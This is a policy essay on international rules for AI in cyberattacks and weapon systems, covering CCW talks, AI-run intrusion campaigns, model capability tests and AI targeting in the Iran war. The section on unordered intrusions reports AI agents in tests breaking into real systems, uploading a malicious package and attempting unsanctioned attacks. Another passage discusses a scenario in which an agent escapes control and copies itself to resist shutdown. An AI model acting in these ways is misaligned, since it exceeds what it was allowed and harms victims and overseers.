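# International governance of AI in cyberattacks and weapon systems: the gaps and the proposals

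## The claim and the terms it depends on

The international governance of AI in cyberattacks and weapon systems consists of the treaties, voluntary norms and diplomatic forums through which states try to limit two hostile uses of AI, automated cyber-offence and weapons-system optimisation. Automated cyber-offence is the use of AI to carry out some or all steps of a cyberattack with little human direction. Weapons-system optimisation is the use of AI to improve the performance of a weapon or the system that directs it, from design and testing to guidance, targeting and coordination.

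No treaty deals specifically with AI in cyberattacks or in weapon systems. The closest candidate would cover lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention in those functions. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to work towards an accord on LAWS by 2028 but left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A permanent UN forum on cyber issues, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026.

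Experts often worry about both uses at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for AI-built cyber weapons, new or enhanced weapons, and mass harm. One reason for the pairing is that both uses can draw on the same general-purpose model, an AI model trained for many tasks that can serve civilian and military users. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes two incidents involving one such model, Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used it for espionage, and the US defense secretary threatened to end a $200 million contract unless the company gave the military unrestricted access.

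### The argument in four premises

The case for new global rules runs roughly like this:

1. AI can now carry out cyberattacks and improve weapons.
2. The resulting harm crosses borders, so no state can contain it alone.
3. No existing multilateral framework (a standing set of rules or an institution agreed by many states, whether binding or voluntary) reduces that harm.
4. An international agreement or institution could.

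Few authors defend all four, but Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) come close in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They warned that AI could help create cyberweapons that write code, scan software for weaknesses and produce malware that keeps changing its form. Because both the use of AI products and the effects of misuse cross borders, they thought national regulation might be ineffective even inside the country that passed it. However, the paper is about highly capable general-purpose systems and doesn't make the argument for weapon systems.

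Later evidence supports the premise about capability. By November 2025 Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the intrusion work. Garcia (2026) writes in the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that several countries now use decision-support systems on the battlefield, meaning software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. One can still dispute how much the AI adds, but it is much harder to dispute that states use it.

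The premise about borders holds for cyberattacks and weapons for different reasons. In the Claude campaign, the attackers, the company that ran the model and the targets were in different countries, so no one government had authority over all of them. Most governments also cannot examine the tools that attackers may soon have. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described only a few governments and institutions as having access to the strongest cyber-capable models. With weapons, the reason is rivalry between states. Garcia argues that faster AI-assisted forces push adversaries to build the same, so a state that holds back alone may only fall behind.

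A government that hosts the leading developers is a large exception, because it can contain a good deal by itself, at least until a comparable model appears elsewhere. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, which, as Csernatoni and Pawlak note, in effect disabled them for every customer.

The last premise, that an international agreement would help, is the most speculative. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument on LAWS by the end of 2026, a deadline they have now missed, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Ho and colleagues, who sketch four possible institutions, are more guarded. They propose monitoring compliance "where feasible" and expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult.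 The other three premises don't establish this one, because even if a problem is global, serious and ungoverned, an agreement may not help.

### "No framework exists" and "no framework mitigates"

Most of the dispute is over the premise that no framework reduces the harm, and part of it arises because people conflate two claims. The European's *AI in cyber warfare* is wrong about the law when it makes the stronger claim that "there are no regulations being imposed on cyber warfare" and apparently none on autonomous weapons either.

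International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties apply whatever weapon is used, and News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) states that they cover autonomous weapons. But IHL applies only in armed conflict, and many hostile cyber operations take place outside one. In 2015 a UN expert group proposed eleven voluntary norms for states' conduct in cyberspace, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure.

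Frameworks exist, but whether they mitigate anything is open to argument. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* holds that the UN "has addressed several gaps in multilateral governance". The paper cites a UN working group on cyber security, whose final report in July 2025 took up AI-generated malware and deepfakes, and whose members agreed by consensus on the importance of keeping AI systems secure. It argues that a norm addressing behaviour and intent already covers an attacker who switches to AI, so no new mandate is needed. Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) likewise counts the application of international law to cyberspace among the achievements that AI diplomacy could build on, though it also warns about slowness.

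This argument works well when a state deliberately launches an AI-run attack, but it is weaker when machines react by themselves. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) point out that cyber norms assume that a human intended every action, while an automated defence may have to isolate part of a power grid within milliseconds, before anyone has made a decision.

The two sides differ surprisingly little on results. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* concedes that UN efforts will have "a limited impact" as long as the main AI cyber powers resist meaningful constraint. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that, apart from autonomous weapons, much of the discussion of military AI in 2025 was still exploratory and focused on agreeing on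 terminology and naming concerns. Garcia goes further and sees "no universal norms" on AI in warfare. That is defensible if it means norms written specifically for AI, since she also holds that international humanitarian law applies.

*Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson's commentary for the European think tank ECDPM, raises the most serious problem for the argument as a whole. Pearson sees the eroding will to uphold norms as a greater danger than missing norms. The United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. If Pearson is right, this strengthens the premise that current frameworks do not work, but it weakens the premise that a new one would, because governments that ignore existing rules may also ignore new ones.

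### Kinds of rule and ways of agreeing them

A binding rule creates a legal duty for the states that accept it, usually by ratifying a treaty or a protocol, which is an addition to a treaty. A voluntary rule creates only a political expectation, so a government that breaks it may be embarrassed but has not breached a legal duty. The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI is voluntary. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in the SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe it as soft law and report that 63 countries adopted its 20 proposed actions, while China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not adopt them. Even for binding rules, states mostly rely on pressure from each other, because there is no world police force to enforce treaties.

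The consensus rule, which the CCW uses, limits what states can agree on because one objecting state can block a decision. Boulanin, in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, shows how the rule weakened one sentence in 2023. The chair of the talks had proposed that the people responsible for a weapon must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable it. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that existing law does not require this. After several revisions, the text affirmed only that "control", no longer "human control", is needed to uphold compliance with international law. In *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, predicts that the consensus rule will also lead to "lowest-common-denominator agreements" in the Global Mechanism.

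The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. In October 2026, 163 states used a resolution in one of its committees to call for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. A month later the CCW parties, which include many of the same states but decide by consensus, could not agree on a mandate for a binding one. But Assembly resolutions do not create treaty obligations, and Garcia doubts that the major military powers would join the talks if they moved to New York. Consensus produces thin texts partly because it keeps those powers in the negotiations.

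Agreements also differ in who takes part. A multilateral agreement is open to many states, including rivals. A bilateral agreement has two parties. As an example, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the understanding between the leaders of China and the United States that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Small-group or "minilateral" agreements join governments that already trust each other, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), who have issued joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely. A minilateral group can still be large. The International Counter Ransomware Initiative has 74 members, though it leaves out Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, the states whose hackers its founders worry about most.

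### Why cyber operations and autonomous weapons have separate forums

The split is largely an accident of who raised each subject and where. Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998, and the work went to a series of expert groups under the committee in New York that handles disarmament and international security. Autonomous weapons came up as a human rights matter in 2013, when the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Christof Heyns, reported on robots that could select and engage targets by themselves. Key delegations in Geneva thought the subject belonged to arms control and the law of war, and in 2014 it moved to the CCW, which already dealt with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

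Each forum then developed its own specialists and disputes. In 2017, the Geneva group accepted that international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapon systems. This was fairly easy to accept because everyone there was discussing weapons in armed conflict. In New York that same year, talks in an expert group on cyber security broke down, mainly over how international law applies to cyber conflict. Some governments feared that applying humanitarian law to computer networks would treat cyberspace as a battlefield in peacetime.

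The arrangement works well enough for a missile or a piece of malware, but it does not clearly cover a general-purpose model that can help with both. The UN's new AI bodies do not fill this gap because, as Bruun and colleagues note, their mandates cover only non-military uses.

### Five tests for a framework

"Mitigates" is too vague to test a treaty against. A governance gap is a harmful use that existing rules do not name, do not bind, do not check or do not change in practice. This definition suggests more exact questions, and older treaties show how rules can fail on each of these points.

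*Scope* is whether the text covers the conduct in question. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it expressly excludes blindness as a side effect of other legitimate military lasers. The same injury could therefore come from a banned weapon or from a laser the protocol doesn't ban.

*Legal force* means whether a text is binding, and on whom. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, is a binding treaty. Many states joined it with reservations that kept their right to retaliate with such weapons, so for them it in effect prohibited only first use.

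*Membership* refers to whether the capable states have joined. Governments negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the UN, where the large military powers could not veto it, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting ban.

*Checking* means whether anyone could find a breach. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, joined it, and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years. Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

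The last test, *effect*, is whether behaviour has changed. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines does badly on membership, since the same three powers are outside it. Yet a 2021 article in the German magazine Stern about an earlier failure of the CCW talks, *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, cited mines as a case where a group of willing states had largely succeeded in putting pressure on the rest. A framework can therefore fail one test and still do some good, though the good may not last. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine convention, citing the threat from Russia.

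Effect is also the hardest of the five to establish. If a government calls off a cyberattack because of a norm, outsiders will probably never hear of it, whereas every attack that goes ahead and becomes public counts as evidence against the norm. Anyone who argues that no framework mitigates the risk can reasonably claim that nobody has demonstrated a reduction, but showing that there has been none would require evidence about attacks that never happened.

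## What counts as an automated cyberattack, and how far AI has taken it

Cyberattacks that use AI differ in how much of the work it does. In an *AI-advised* attack, a hacker might ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar system or polish a deceptive email, but does everything else by hand. This does not count as automated cyber-offence because a human directs every step. In a *supervised* attack, AI carries out most of the steps while people choose the target and approve the important decisions. In an *autonomous* attack, AI gets a goal and works out the rest, including what to do when something fails.

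The espionage campaign that used Claude was a supervised attack. Anthropic estimated in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, testing it and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

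That percentage measures only labour. The humans did little of the work, but they made nearly all the decisions that a court or a diplomat would care about. The attackers would have complied with a rule that only required a human to approve each serious step. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it reported.

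Within a year, the same way of working had spread well beyond one state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, extortion gangs and a lone political activist who all let AI run most of an operation, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to how a typical hacker works. But its broader study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse found that high-risk actors now stood out by how much of the attack they handed to AI rather than by technical skill.

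Autonomous attacks are rarer in the public evidence. The security company Deepwatch describes one in *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*. The attacker had switched off the requirement for human approval, but a person still started the complete attack cycle by sending a single chat message. At least one attempt to break in failed.

### What AI speeds up at each stage

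Most attacks involve finding a weakness, gaining entry, spreading through the victim's network, and taking or damaging data.

AI may have changed the search for weaknesses more than any other part of a cyberattack. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), security researcher Florian Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they studied valuable targets closely while everyone else got crude automated scans. Because computing is cheap, AI agents can now examine a small firm's forgotten web pages as closely as attackers once examined a bank's, and the firm is no longer protected by being obscure.

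Automation mainly helps attackers break in faster. A published software fix contains clues about the flaw it repairs. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes Google's threat analysts, who reported that attackers increasingly automate the work of turning a fix into a usable attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the FBI has seen attackers go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

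Once inside, attackers have to move between systems without losing access. In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems after the operators had given permission. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic described the following year went further, using agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Defenders slow such groups down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, but this now delays the groups less than it used to.

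AI also speeds up theft. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters extracted login credentials belonging to more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers now also use AI to sort stolen data by value, which would take analysts a long time.

Most of the detailed public cases concern theft, and there is much less evidence about the use of AI to cause deliberate damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028.

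### The rise in the autumn of 2026

*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that about fifty experts who met in Washington in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental. One of them observed that criminals had little reason to build new tools because they were making plenty of money with their existing methods. That judgement was reasonable at the time but was soon out of date, partly because criminals no longer had to build tools.

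An agentic offensive framework is software that connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan steps, read the results and try again. Several of these frameworks began as products for legitimate security testing. The best known is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released as open-source software. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August, including against South Korean financial institutions, where they took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies kept circulating.

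In guidance of 24 November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Six days later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no figure.

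On 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns in which AI tools carried out various stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement. It had seen these campaigns target critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* also relays a New York Times report that US officials increasingly suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to breach several government systems, including an unclassified one that the CIA uses. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied it in a statement that also called for new international rules on cyber security.

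Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many are thought to involve AI, but the figure is not limited to those.

In the UK, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, received more attention than any of these. The department announced disruption to its online services on 27 November. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that three days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that it was "an AI-enabled attack" and cited the "speed and nature of the activity". The speed suggests AI but doesn't prove it, because conventional attack software is also fast, and the government has not named the tools or the attackers.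 The department itself took services offline as a precaution. It kept paying benefits, put 600 extra staff on its helplines and had found no evidence of lost customer data.

This evidence leaves little doubt that AI-run attacks became more common, but it doesn't show how much total harm they added. Britain's NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 (techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*), compared with 204 the year before (The Independent, *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*). If it counted in the same way both times, serious attacks fell by more than half while AI was improving rapidly. However, that reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the rise that the NCSC describes.

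### What the strongest models can do in tests

Attackers mostly use cheap models, so their attacks don't show the full extent of what AI can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long they would take human experts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models released that spring exceeded the trend.

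AISI also builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended network and found that it performed significantly better than earlier models. By late autumn AISI was using Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Infosecurity Magazine reported these results in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

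AISI ran this test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Peter Haigh of the NCSC added that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in one of the company's test suites, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

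### How the ability spreads to open-weight models

A company that runs its own model can refuse requests and ban users, as Anthropic did after the 2025 campaign. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the model's learned parameters. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI also found that users can easily bypass the open-weight models' safeguards. It cautioned that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps of spring 2026.

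The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The precaution removed some hacking ability, but general progress added several times more. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and cannot now recall them.

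Attackers do use models of this kind. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common behind ARTEX. Low-cost versions of DeepSeek were well ahead, and the FBI also named Kimi. Its alert provides little evidence about K3.1 Pro, because it covered activity since August and came only nine days after that version's weights came out. Still, cheaper and weaker models were evidently enough for that autumn's intrusions.

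### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The definition of automated cyber-offence does not easily fit a group of incidents from 2026 in which AI companies' own agents entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed four of them between July and September. It had asked Claude models to attack simulated targets in security tests, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

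Other developers had similar incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. AISI also had an incident during a routine cyber evaluation. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, AISI had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet, and human review was critical in limiting the damage. After the first disclosures, the NCSC warned that some models had also shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet.

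These incidents clearly count as automated cyberattacks if we judge by conduct, because AI carried out the steps of an intrusion with little human direction and the victim's systems were as exposed as if a criminal had broken in. But no state ordered them and nobody wanted to harm the organisations concerned, so they don't count if an attack requires a hostile purpose. It seems most sensible to call them automated intrusions but not automated cyber-offence, because "offence" implies an attacker. A company that points an agent at a practice target and hits a real one has had an accident, possibly a negligent one.

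An international agreement not to launch AI-run attacks would not have prevented these incidents, because they could have happened without anyone breaking it. A duty to contain agents during tests, and to tell the victim's government promptly when containment fails, would have helped. Such accidents may not stay rare. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations than OpenAI's previous models had.

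An accidental intrusion could also be mistaken for espionage, because it leaves much the same traces. This does not seem to have happened in any of the disclosed cases. But if a company's agent breaks into a rival country's military network, that country's government may have to decide how to respond before anyone has established that the intrusion was a mistake.

### Could a military cyber agent cause a catastrophe?

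Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state could make accidents of this kind far worse. They think AI safety researchers have missed the danger because they focus on superintelligence, and military ethicists because they focus on physical weapons. Their argument depends on five premises, some stronger than others.

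Using a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, Dubber and Lazar find published examples of AI performing every stage except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the network and does it. They see the remaining problem as mostly one of combining these capabilities. Later evidence supports this view. When the GPT-6 models broke into Zero Energy, they found their own path through a hardened network without human help.

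**States will build such agents and aim them at critical infrastructure.** Threatening a rival's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful form of coercion. Dubber and Lazar add that a small country might want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the country's leadership, and that rivalry will push states to field agents before testing them properly. States are already interested in attacking infrastructure. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the UK and EU governments blame Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people. The dead hand is more doubtful, because a government would have to entrust its last act of retaliation to software that might fail or strike the wrong country, with nobody left to call it off.

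**The owner may lose control** because a deployment goes wrong or because an agent escapes its development environment. This was largely conjecture when the paper came out, but the incidents of 2026 have made it more credible. Even so, an agent that strays outside a test falls far short of one that can survive its makers' attempts to shut it down.

**An AI agent that escaped human control could copy itself until it was impossible to shut down.** This is Dubber and Lazar's central argument. They compare a drone that escapes human control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. A software agent could keep going by placing copies, or fragments of its model, on computers around the world and replacing whatever the defenders removed. They concede that a model split across distant machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but they think well-resourced states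 could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

This is also the premise with the least evidence. Strong models need a lot of specialised hardware, which somebody owns and can switch off. Criminals got around this in an operation Amazon observed, using stolen access keys to pay for AI that then searched for more keys, The Vanguard USA reports. An agent that operated this way would not have to carry its own model, but it would depend on companies that can cancel the keys.

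**The resulting damage could be catastrophic.** Dubber and Lazar point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. Neither could adapt to what it found, and an agent that could might do much more damage. But their example of a disaster at the lower end of the catastrophic scale is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, and no known cyberattack has killed close to that many. To cause a disaster of that size, an agent would probably have to keep power or water off across a large area for weeks while engineers tried to restore them by hand.

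Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that such a large program would be detected, by listing breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection. This is a fair reply, though today's frameworks are noisy and favor speed over stealth. The paper makes a good case that states could soon have dangerous autonomous cyber weapons, but a much weaker one that such a weapon would be impossible to eradicate. It is also awkward to cite in support of a treaty, because Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work and prefer defensive measures.

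### Faster attacks, familiar methods

Agencies that deal with actual attacks describe AI's effect in more measured terms. CISA says the new frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, likewise says AI has not led to new ways to attack, in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through four familiar routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

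This is a strong reply to the claim that AI has made defence hopeless, but a weaker one to the claim that AI has increased the risk. A ten-year-old weakness does no harm until someone has the time to exploit it, and skilled attackers' time used to be scarce. Reuters found that one extortion gang had so many victims that it told a company trying to give in to its demands, "We are too busy currently" (also quoted in TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*). A fast attack can also defeat a defence that would otherwise have worked. As Roth notes, an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline takes an hour.

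Ordinary security measures also protect only the organisations that use them. Haigh acknowledged that his advice after the Zero Energy test was not new, and Horne complains that Britain has spent decades "doing tech on the cheap". Some of the advice is also demanding, as Haigh wants organisations to find and fix weaknesses within hours, not days. Zero Energy had strong controls and no deliberately planted way in, so good practice may be less effective once attackers can use models as capable as the ones in that test.

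Defenders also have AI, and they have one advantage over attackers: they can search their own code first. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used advanced AI to look for vulnerabilities in UK government code and found hundreds of potential issues. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed out updates after AI-assisted research uncovered two critical flaws in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites rely on. Finding those flaws first was a success for defence, but attackers can study each published fix to learn how to attack systems that have not yet installed it.

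Defenders are held back mostly by the harm their own agents could do, such as shutting down the wrong server in a hospital, while an attacker's agent can try a thousand things and break some of them. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, and expects that automated defence might struggle to keep up with automated attack unless organisations approach it differently. He would start by automating low-risk actions, often ones that only advise a human. For now, attackers probably gain more from AI agents than defenders do. Better tools for finding and fixing flaws could reverse this for organisations that can afford them, but the NCSC already sees a widening gap between those that use AI to strengthen their defences and those with weak security.

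## What it means to optimise a weapon system with AI

Optimising a weapon system with AI covers four activities, and a rule that works well for one may have no effect on the others. An engineer who uses AI to redesign a missile's fins and an officer who uses it to choose the missile's target are both optimising a weapon system, but only the officer is close to a decision about who dies.

*Design and testing* happen before a weapon enters service. Engineers can use AI to search possible designs and to simulate trials that would be slow or expensive to run. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads for the United States, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer for national security research. It said it would share the models with the two other US nuclear weapons laboratories. Outsiders can't tell how much of the research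 concerns warheads.

AI can also *improve a weapon already in the field* by helping it steer, recognise objects or coordinate with other weapons. The Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. Its director, Ihor Matviyuk, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the enemy camouflages them.

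*Decision support* uses AI outside the weapon itself, to help people decide what to strike and how. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications, proposes targets, and suggests which unit should strike them and with what. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, after US forces had attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Iraq's government said civilian sites were among those hit.

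*Full autonomy*, the defining feature of LAWS, means that no human approves each target. It doesn't require modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, flies over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto their source. The evidence about weapons that target people is more disputed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone cannot attack without an operator's command.

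In practice, these activities overlap. Better recognition software helps an operator find targets, but it also removes one of the main reasons for having an operator. An army could end up with a fully autonomous weapon through a series of minor improvements, without deciding to build one.

### Why optimisation is hard to regulate

Arms control usually deals with objects that inspectors can define, count or destroy, such as mines and missiles. Optimisation is a process, and it may change only a weapon's software, which is much harder to inspect than a missile. A drone that recognises vehicles better than it did last month looks the same from the outside.

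The process also has no natural end. Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. As Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir kept extending it until it could draw on many kinds of data and recommend what to attack. Perhaps no single update turned a video-analysis tool into a targeting system, so it is hard to say when a treaty on targeting systems should have started to apply.

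A treaty could require states to freeze a weapon's software once they have approved it, but a strict freeze would also block updates that make a system safer. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, Palantir gave Maven new functions for rechecking the intelligence behind a target.

General-purpose models make the problem worse. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and commanders could then generate target lists and rank the targets by importance. Military Times reports that the model also drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government, while defending one of Elon Musk's data centres in a lawsuit, acknowledged that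 his model Grok had also played a part in the war.

None of these models is a weapon, and the military versions may be barely different from the ones civilians use. In Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, a former senior US official described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". An agreement restricting the models themselves would therefore affect many people who have nothing to do with war. If it restricted only their military use, states would need to know what other countries' armies do with software anyone can buy. It's probably easier to regulate the decisions people make with an improved weapon than the improvement itself.

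### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 US strikes in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders could now identify a target, choose a course of action and carry it out "all from one system".

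On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though some counts exceed 170. On 7 March, President Trump said Iran was responsible. ProPublica reported that the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and that the US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, so most of what the public knows about the investigation comes from anonymous officials.

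The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* recounts the sequence of events those officials described to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. For years, satellite images had shown a playground and walls separating the school from the base. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

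When negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab site and remained confident that it was military. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

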